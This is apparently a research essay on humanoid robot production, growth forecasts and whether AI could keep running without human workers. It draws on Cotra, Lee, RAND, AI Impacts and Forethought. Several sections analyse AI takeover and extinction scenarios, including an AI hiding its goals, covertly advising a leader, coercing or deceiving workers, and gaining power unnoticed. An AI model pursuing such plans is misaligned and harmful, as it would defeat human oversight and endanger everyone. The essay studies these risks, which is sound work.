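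Few of these robots do work that would make them hard to replace. Counterpoint found that entertainment, performances, research and the collection of training data still accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. TechNode reports that over 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" may well include robots that greet customers or dance in shopping centres.

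The market is also narrow. Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half, and customers in China bought more than 85%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Investors have also become more cautious, and monthly investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics. Output could keep rising for a while on money already raised, but a demand shock like the one Epoch imagines would need customers who wanted robots for their labour.

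### Checking the makers' claims

A company can announce the capacity of a production line, the number of robots it has built, or the number it has shipped to customers, and these figures can be very different.

AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, announced that it had built 20,000 by September 2026 (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)). The research firm Omdia estimates that it shipped over 5,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and AgiBot reports 9,700 for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint puts its share of third-quarter shipments at 28.8%, or about 4,600 robots. These figures add up to just over 19,000, so the claim is believable, though the check is not fully independent because many shipment counts rely on what the companies report.

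The figures for UBTech, another Chinese maker, are harder to reconcile. Its half-year report gives 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint's estimate of UBTech's share for the third quarter, 19.8%, implies about 3,200 in three months. UBTech has a new line of robots for reception work, so sales may have jumped. Counterpoint may also include smaller models that UBTech's figure excludes.

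The largest gap between capacity and output is at Tesla. In October 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned to have a line by the end of 2026 that could make one million Optimus robots a year (Tesla North, *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Tesla stopped making two car models at its factory in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and used the space for the line. On 21 October, Musk announced that "early production" had begun and that most of the line was in place, but said reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Tesla converted the plant in under six months, slightly faster than Epoch's range for the United States, but reaching the full rate seems likely to take at least twice as long.

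Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report that Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Most stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection. Counterpoint's shipment counts seem to leave these robots out. Its top five companies for the third quarter are all Chinese, with Galbot fifth at 5%, or about 800 robots, which Tesla would pass in three weeks at 300 a week.

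Musk's target is 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). If "several hundred" means 400, output has to grow 50-fold in about 16 months, or about 19-fold a year, compared with less than fivefold a year in any of Epoch's wartime cases. One company starting from a low base can grow faster than a whole industry, but this growth would still be extraordinary.

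Several problems make delays likely. On Tesla's second-quarter call, Musk said Optimus was the hardest product the company has ever had to scale up, because almost every part is new and no supply chain exists. Lambert mentions fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that cannot maintain quality in large volumes. Epoch thought the world's current reducer output could support only half a million robots a year, so to build a million a year, Tesla would have to make its own reducers or get suppliers to expand quickly.

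Musk's forecasts for Tesla's Optimus robot have been too optimistic before. He predicted 5,000 robots for 2025 (The Verge, *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon*), but Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, by Omdia's count. In December 2026, he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

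Tesla is building a second Optimus factory, in Texas. Work began in late March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*). The factory's planned capacity is 10 million robots a year, the top of the range Epoch considers plausible for the whole world by the end of 2030. The frame went up quickly, but if the Fremont factory is a guide, the slow part starts after the machines are installed.

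### Yearly output and working robots

How much physical work an AI could get done depends on how many robots are working, which can be much higher or lower than the number made each year. If factories make P robots a year and each lasts L years, the number working eventually settles at P × L. Making ten million robots a year would sustain 50 million if each lasted five years, but only 20 million if each lasted two.

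During rapid growth, a robot's lifetime matters much less, because most robots are new. Suppose output doubles every year. If robots last three years, the stock is 1.75 times this year's output, since last year's output was half as large and the previous year's a quarter as large. If they last ten years, the stock is just under twice this year's output. Making robots more durable would therefore do little to speed up the first stage of growth, as long as they last at least a couple of years.

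Once growth slows, replacing worn-out robots becomes a heavy burden. Keeping 100 million robots in service that each last five years would take 20 million new ones a year, twice the top of the range Epoch considers plausible for humanoids at the end of 2030.

The need for repairs limits the robot workforce at every stage. If each robot is out of action one day in four, 100 robots do the work of 75. A robot whose hands wear out long before its legs also needs spare hands, which use some of the same small motors and gears as new robots. Fragile hands therefore reduce the number of working robots as well as their skill.

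Almost all humanoid robots are new, so there is almost no evidence on how long they last in daily work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and the company's later counts imply that customers received about 54,000 between January 2025 and September 2026. Even if every one still works, that is roughly the workforce of a single large company, and many are small models bought by universities and entertainers. A sudden improvement in AI could make the suitable robots more useful the same day, but there are very few of them.

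### Drones and wheeled robots

The argument that there are too few robots is much weaker for types that factories already make in the tens of millions. In 2025, the world made about 1,000 times as many drones and 2,000 times as many wheeled robots as humanoids. These machines would not need nine doublings to become numerous enough to matter.

Drones are also easier to make. They need no high-precision reducers, and Ukraine's suppliers, which started in workshops with no conventional factories, came to make more than two million small drones a year. Epoch's table of demand shocks gives only a modest acceleration for drones, from a growth factor of 1.11 a year to 1.32. That is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's record and may understate how fast their numbers can grow. Propellers, and perhaps chips, would eventually become scarce, but propeller makers could expand more easily than gear makers.

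Drones cannot replace human workers, however many there are. The time it takes to build robots is therefore a reason to expect a long wait for a robot workforce, but little reason to expect a long wait before the misuse of drones and vehicles that people have already bought.

Companies could also build a robot workforce from arms mounted on wheeled bases, which would not need to walk. They already make about 35 times as many robot arms as humanoids. Most of those arms are designed to stay in one place in a factory. Arms also need precision gears, so using them instead of humanoids would not end the gear shortage. But production would start from a much larger industry, so counting only humanoids underestimates how many useful robots the world could build in the first few years.

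## Why an AI would need robots to do without people

Until factories have made enough capable robots, people will do most of the physical work that keeps AI running. Yudkowsky pictures a conflict with AI that is as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. In a blog post, the research group AI Impacts argues that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. The power plants that supply its data centres have countless parts that break and need replacing. GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, also wear out, after about five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each step.

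### From quartz to chips to repair

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defined this dependence in a way that people could forecast. The definition covers a set of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Together these are self-sufficient if the AIs could keep multiplying indefinitely after all humans died at once.

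Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that to stay switched on, AI systems would operate swarms of robots to keep maintaining their power supply, chips and buildings, and eventually replace them. Making more copies of themselves would be easy at first, because the AIs could shrink their models or write more efficient code to fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The robots would also have to build data centres for the chips and power stations to run them.

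Because the definition says "indefinitely," the AIs would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, cope with pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what humans know.

The milestone depends on both what AI can do and what work people have handed over to it. An AI that could run power stations does not meet the definition if people still run them. Cotra expects the handover to be quick. She doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

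The industry is currently nowhere near the milestone. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major part of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but those machines would sit idle without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything on their own, however slowly. An AI industry that had reached adequacy at every step, from the mine to the data centre, would be just about self-sufficient.

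People would probably become less necessary in stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machines building an industry in space, describes dependence on human-controlled resources as "neither binary nor permanent". Early operations would import high-precision components, specialised tools and spare parts from Earth, and later ones would make more of these themselves. On Earth, too, chips and precision parts are likely to be among the last things machines can make without human help, because making them requires the most exact equipment and the most specialised knowledge.

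### Extinction and takeover

An AI that wanted to survive would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but not before it took control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any realistic way to regain influence over the future, though they may remain prosperous. They insist that each outcome needs its own argument, and that anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why scattered survivors could not adapt.

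RAND, an American research organisation, tried to construct such an argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

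They examined three ways of killing everyone. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Engineered pandemics were a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The third method was to heat the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, if the AI could have them produced without anyone stopping it.

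The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people's help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last is close to Cotra's milestone but less demanding, because an AI could finish killing people without being able to multiply forever. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that once enough people had died in the pandemic scenario, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

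An AI that depends on human workers could lose them well before humanity died out. As a rough illustration, suppose keeping AI running takes 20 million people, and a pandemic kills 99.99% of humanity regardless of occupation. Hundreds of thousands of people would still be alive, but only about 2,000 of them would be from that workforce, and they would be scattered around the world with no reason to go to work.

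The heating scenario fits this argument less well. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep warming the planet long after the AI had lost power. The Sociable's summary of the report lists large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the goal of extinction as requirements for this scenario, but does not mention surviving without people. An AI that did not care about its own survival might therefore cause extinction without being self-sufficient.

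AI Impacts accepts this limit. Its argument is about an AI with long-term goals, which must survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power, but AI Impacts notes that some humans commit murder-suicide. Dependence on people therefore gives a calculating AI a reason to wait, but it offers little protection against an AI that is reckless or overestimates its own abilities.

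It also does not prevent a takeover that leaves people alive. Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that losing control would come first and extinction could follow at any time. An AI securely in charge could wait as long as it liked for robots. Control might also pass to AI without any attack. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes later work by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, who modelled how AI could gradually erode people's ability to make their own decisions. People could keep running the power stations throughout this process.

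### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In their Asterisk debate, Lee put the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. He bases this forecast on earlier robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots at George Mason University, where they carried lunch to people at four miles an hour. They seemed useful and needed no major breakthrough, so he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still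 not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects some mixture of repairs, reliability and thin profits.

Cotra expects a much shorter delay than Lee, a couple of years, partly because she has fewer robots in mind. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, whereas Lee imagines replacing workers throughout the economy. Denain and Rivière consider production of up to 10 million humanoids a year plausible for the end of 2030. At that rate, factories could make a few million in months, but a billion would take a century unless output kept growing.

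#### Bodies, brains and repairs

They also disagree about whether the relevant growth in robots has already begun. If Cotra is right that software is the main thing holding back today's humanoids, the existing robots are early members of the eventual workforce, and forecasters can extrapolate their numbers as they do for solar panels or batteries. If Lee is right that the bodies are also inadequate, forecasters can learn little from today's production figures about when suitable robots will be common.

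Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once a factory is making a product that works, but he is more worried about upkeep. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to make a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Hands may similarly depend on living tissue that can repair itself, unlike steel and plastic.

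A business will not buy a robot that goes back to the factory every week, but an AI with no other way to survive might accept one. Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could get by with ones that broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Repairs become a serious obstacle when millions of robots need them, because robots also have to do the repairing.

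#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's other main argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and have never fully put into words. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI Impacts makes a similar point and adds that other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy. To make chips, robots would therefore need this expertise as well as good hands, just as people do.

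Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this work before any takeover, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that more capable AIs might teach themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes.

The two then disagreed about how profitable automation would be. Lee suspected that chip factories have already automated most routine work and that the remaining workers are there to fix machines at awkward hours, so replacing them would save some salaries without making a factory much faster. Cotra answered that the benefit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier, the moderator, said that attempts to move production to the United States run into a shortage of trained people. If so, that shortage gives companies a reason to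 record what trained workers know and teach it to machines.

Cotra's case is fairly convincing for chip factories, where automation is lucrative. It is weaker for the thousands of ordinary parts and materials that chip factories depend on, as Collier suggested, because there is less money in automating the production of something like an obscure valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time through very broad training, and she thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. Neither had figures on how much of the relevant knowledge is already in a form that an AI could use.

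#### What would change their minds

Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". If robots improve quickly but factories make few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that specialised machines still need a person beside them. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids, and how much physical work machines had taken over at TSMC and in power stations. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for a couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

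By late 2026, some of these signs supported Cotra's view, since humanoid shipments and language models' skill at controlling robots had both risen sharply. But most buyers did not buy the humanoids to do work, so the shipments are weak evidence that robots are starting to replace people who work beside machines. Cotra's measure of physical automation in the AI industry, which she describes as a research project that somebody could do, would be more informative.

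### How many people an AI needs

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. One is the point at which a limited number of people could keep an AI population running. The number matters, as does whether those people must be experts or could be anyone with a camera and an earpiece who follows the AI's instructions.

Her guess is that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. It is only a guess, and the answer depends on how much of the wider economy one counts. An electrician at a data centre obviously belongs in the total, but the electrician also eats food that somebody grew. If the true number were 20 million, and the AI population stayed the same size, automation would reduce it as follows:

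| Share of the human work automated | People still needed |
|---|---|
| None beyond today's level | 20 million |
| 99% | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 |

An AI that depends on 20 million people needs whole societies to function, with food, wages and some public order. It could not easily threaten or deceive them all, and a strike by a small fraction might cripple it. If it needed only 2,000, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. They could live in a single compound, and the AI would no longer have a practical reason to keep anyone else alive.

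Lee doubts that the number can fall so far, because the last 1% of the work is scattered. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be there for the rest. He is sure that the number of people needed would be more than thousands, but does not know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

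His point means the simple percentages in the table could be too optimistic for the AI. If an AI relied on 10,000 sites and each needed four people to cover it around the clock, it would need at least 40,000 people, however little each did. It could lower that figure by closing sites, stockpiling materials, or sending repair crews from place to place and tolerating long breakdowns. All of these would slow its growth, which a business would resist but a patient AI might accept.

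Businesses also have an incentive to leave the last 1% unautomated. Lee notes that for most tasks a simple machine can do 90% of the job cheaply if a person sets a box of parts next to it, so buying a humanoid to carry the box makes little sense. Businesses could therefore automate a great deal and still need people in thousands of places. An AI that wanted to be rid of those people would have to pay for robots that nobody else had a reason to buy, and people might notice the purchases.

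### Starting from one small site

An AI that outlived humanity would need to run only part of the economy, since much of it exists to feed, house and entertain people. The AI could also use everything people left behind. It could begin with one data centre, a field of solar panels, some robots, and warehouses full of spare parts.

This considerably weakens the claim that the AI would soon stop. A gas power station stops when its gas runs out, but solar panels commonly last 25 years or more. If chips last six years in constant use and the AI ran only a tenth of its stock at a time, the stock could last 60 years, provided the unused chips did not deteriorate. More efficient software would let it do more thinking on fewer chips. A well-prepared AI might have decades to learn how to make new chips.

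It would need working robots from the first day, though, and enough of them to reproduce. Suppose each robot lasts L years and the group builds b new robots a year for every robot it has. The number of robots can grow only if

b × L > 1

If robots last two years, every ten of them have to build more than five new ones a year, as well as clean solar panels, replace chips and find materials. Scavenged motors and gears would make building robots much easier at first. Eventually the robots would have to make those parts and the machines that produce them.

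The robots of 2026 are far from letting an AI do without people. Even the best language model fails most of the hardest tests on physical robots, and nothing in those results suggests that a group of robots could maintain a data centre for a year, let alone build more robots from scrap. But the results are weak evidence of how well a much more capable AI would control the same robots.

AI Impacts adds that an AI could not be confident of surviving without people unless it had practised, and that such practice would be easy to notice. People may find it hard to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals, but it should be much easier to see that it is running its own chip factory. This safeguard would fail if people wanted the AI to run the factory. Cotra expects companies to automate these steps as fast as they can. If they do, the AI would practise openly and at their expense. She also expects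 a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining workers are.

The small site works best if people are already gone. While people are alive and hostile, a single site is an easy target, and an AI that spread to many sites would need many more robots to maintain and defend them.

### Keeping people alive and compliant

An AI could keep its human workers until robots can take over. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a version in which an AI gains power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a leader. It has robots built there, starting with humanoids that operate machines designed for people, and attacks the rest of the world only when the robots can replace human workers. The essay suggests that building the robots might take about a year, with chip factories the main difficulty, but gives no supporting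 calculation. It also says the robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable with the whole world's, which seems very hard to do in a year or to hide.

AI Impacts doubts that an AI could enslave or persuade everyone it needed. These people work for different companies in different countries, so the AI could not just pick the most gullible. In persuasion experiments so far, people have shifted their opinions and run harmless errands, which is far less than controlling an industry against its workers' will.

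The AI might not need to control people so tightly. They already maintain data centres and power stations because it is their job, and they would probably continue as long as they were paid and did not realise that anything had changed. This is much better evidence than any persuasion experiment, because it covers the whole existing workforce, but it applies only to a takeover that goes unnoticed. If people discovered that an AI had seized power, they could stop work or cut its electricity, and they could survive a long blackout far better than the AI could.

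Many human governments have overcome this kind of resistance by force, using human police and soldiers. An AI without robots would also have to recruit people as enforcers and keep them loyal. Armed drones could do some of the enforcement but none of the repairs, so an AI might be able to coerce its workers years before it could replace them.

This objection therefore gives good reason to think that takeover could happen before an AI has robots, but little reason to think that extinction could. People would also have some protection for as long as the AI depended on them. In a later post, Cotra describes a stage she calls "supremacy", at which this protection could end. Output would then rise if people left, because their work would no longer be worth the cost of their food or the trouble of dealing with them.

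### Machines the size of bacteria

An AI could also try to do without robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. The AIs might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

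Machines like these would make the slow growth of robot factories irrelevant. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a population starting from one would reach a tonne after about 60 doublings. With three hours per doubling and unlimited food and energy, that would take about a week. Humanoid robot output needs only about nine doublings to reach 10 million a year, but each takes months.

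They would also solve several of the AI's other problems. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure*, the machines could be hidden until the AI was ready, would need no human workers, and might provide better computing hardware than chips. The paper estimates that it would take a few weeks to order the necessary DNA and a few days for the first machines to multiply. Those figures assume that the AI already has a working design, which is the hardest part.

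Living cells are good evidence that self-copying machines are physically possible. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves out of simple materials. But algae don't make computer chips or repair power lines, and a machine that only copied itself would not keep an AI running. The AI would need self-copying machines that could also build conventional equipment or grow a new kind of computer. Nobody has made either kind, and there has been little progress towards the most ambitious designs, which would assemble objects atom by atom.

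Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident that this route is very unlikely, because nobody knows how quickly an AI much more intelligent than any person could discover new technology. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some alternative to today's robots, but thinks it might take decades to develop. They disagree mostly about how many experiments the AI would need. A superintelligence that could work out nearly everything from existing knowledge might need only a short series of tests, but one that had to learn from thousands of failed designs would need a laboratory for years, with people or robots to do the work.

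## How long robots might lag behind software

An AI that could do all the world's desk work would still have to wait for factories, though it might find ways to shorten the wait. The claim that robots follow software therefore has two parts, that physical automation starts after an intelligence explosion and that it then takes a long time, and the evidence for the first part is much better.

### Why software would come first

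Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI will probably automate desk work before physical work. It reasons that data on physical tasks is scarce, that the real world is messy, and that AI research, the job that matters most for an intelligence explosion, involves a narrower range of tasks.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect an industrial explosion to be slower at first, partly because the underlying technology improves more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. Together, these trends give at least 2.8 times as much AI per dollar each year (2^1.5). Davidson and Hadshar guess that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, which makes it 1.2 to 2 times as efficient each year.

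The feedback loop is also slower for robots, because new robots and factories take years to build, while a company can immediately put copies of a better AI to work on the next version.

In one respect, though, industry has the stronger feedback loop, as Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss in the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* Twice as many robots and factories can make roughly twice as many new ones without any new ideas. AI research depends on new ideas, which may become harder to find, so doubling the number of researchers does not necessarily double the pace of discovery.

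Progress in software might also depend on physical automation. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which a shortage of computing power slows AI research, while construction times and regulation slow automation. AI would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the new chips to get a little smarter again. This would take decades, and robots would improve alongside software instead of long after it. AI 2027 rejects this view because smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips.

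### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three overlapping stages. The first is AI-directed human labour. An AI could instruct individual workers, redesign the process for a whole factory, and change the plans for a large project as soon as one crew fell behind. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three rough factors.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
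|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run firms | about 3 times |
| More people doing manual work | about 2 times |
| All three together | about 10 times |

The exact product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. The figure for workers comes mainly from studies of individual firms, where the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average. For the last factor, Forethought assumes that many people move to manual work after AI takes over their desk jobs.

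All three factors look too high. The best firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and workers advised through an earpiece would not get better machines. In poorer countries most people already do manual work, so there are few desk workers who could move into it. Producing ten times as much would also take far more materials and energy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double even in an enormous investment boom. A quick tenfold gain therefore seems unlikely, but even a twofold gain would matter, because this stage requires no robots and could begin as soon as the software was good enough.

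Human bodies can only work so fast, so further growth would depend on the second stage, in which robots replace human workers. Forethought expects people to keep the jobs where they have the greatest advantage until robots are better at everything. The machines could then multiply without human help. Many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the system as a whole would reproduce, rather than each robot building a copy of itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, but more specialised machines would probably replace them.

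The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster. Similarly, a machine a tenth as wide as another of the same shape and density has ten times as much surface per gram. To estimate how fast such machines could reproduce at most, Forethought looks at animals with brains, which might be able to do complicated work. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks. But these animals, like algae, don't build anything an AI could run on.

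### How long the first doubling would take

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply once they did all the work themselves, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

#### What factories produce

One method compares the value of factories and machines with the value of what they make in a year:

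doubling time ≈ value of physical capital / value of yearly output

In 2022, American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value, which gives 2.1 years. (Forethought prints these totals in billions, but that must be a slip, since the American economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it. It also prints the formula upside down. Neither mistake affects the result.)

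Forethought then adjusts the figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, so the estimate rises a little. The calculation also leaves out the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. The largest adjustment is for better management, because superhuman AI might get two to four times as much output from the same machines. Dividing two years by two to four gives six months to a year, which Forethought summarises as "roughly 1 year or less".

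The simple ratio ignores compounding and wear. If every new machine started work immediately, capital would grow continuously at 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and would double in ln 2/0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. More seriously, the ratio covers only manufacturing. Factories also depend on mines, power stations and railways, which tend to require more capital for each dollar of output.

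#### What a humanoid earns

The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work around the clock (3 times) and as well as the most productive people (2 times). If it cost $100,000 to make:

$100,000 / (6 × $40,000 a year) ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

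This is too optimistic, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which a manufacturer might spread over ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, their earnings would have to cover a new factory in that year, making this part of the cost ten times as high. With a doubling time of two years, it would be five times as high. A robot would have earned $480,000 by then, which is nearly enough to cover this even if the whole $100,000 were factory costs.

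Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two, which would be very expensive. These problems raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then halves it, assuming that half of a robot's cost today pays for human desk work that AI would do almost for free. The result is again about a year or less.

Binder does a similar calculation and gets a payback time of six weeks. The two hypothetical robots earn nearly the same amount, so most of the difference comes from their prices. Binder's costs $30,000. Small changes in assumptions can therefore change the payback time a lot, which may be a reason to trust this method less, as Forethought does. The method also values a robot's work at today's wages, which reflect how scarce workers are, but tens of millions of robots competing for the same jobs would each earn less.

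Forethought's conclusions differ slightly between the main text, which puts the first doubling time at around a year, and the appendix, which ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer figure fits past experience better. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years, even though all three were in great demand.

### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

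Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to include the mines and power stations that a factory needs. Binder's result is not fully independent of Forethought's, which credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method. Binder's calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

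Binder used the American government's tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 402 industries. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. A simplified version of the calculation is:

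x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. A gives the materials that each unit of output uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings needed to produce it. Everything left over goes into new capacity, and g is the resulting growth rate. In an imaginary economy with one industry, each dollar of yearly output might use up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements and require 60 cents of equipment. The economy would then grow by (1 − 0.5 − 0.1)/0.6, or 67% a year, and double in ln 2/0.67 ≈ 1 year.

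Binder also finds a doubling time of roughly a year for the real tables, or well under two years with construction delays. The price of robots makes little difference because robots and chips are such a small part of total output that the growth rate would barely fall if they cost ten times as much. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

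This is the most careful of the estimates, but it assumes the robots will have the necessary skills. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines, since work such as mechanical engineering and animation already requires it to reason about space and predict how objects move. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. This is good evidence that useful work doesn't require a humanlike hand, but weaker evidence that robots would be reliable, because the person wearing the hook notices and corrects mistakes.

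The tables are also too coarse to show a shortage of one kind of part, such as the gears that, according to Denain and Rivière, limit humanoid output.

An economy that can eventually double every year may take longer to double the first time. Binder's simpler 71-sector model assumes that AI able to do all human desk work arrives today. In this model, total output would take several years to double because few automated factories exist and the machine tools for building them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive, and factories might employ more people than before.

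### How learning would speed up growth

All these estimates hold technology constant. In practice, products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. If each new robot took half as much work to build, the number of robots could double in half the time.

Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an exception at 0.2. For robots, Forethought guesses between 1 and 5.

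Suppose the first doubling takes T years, and the doubling time halves after every n doublings. Then m doublings take:

T × (1 − 2^(−m/n)) / (1 − 2^(−1/n)) years

Ten doublings would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000. The table shows how long that would take.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 20 years |
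| 5 | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

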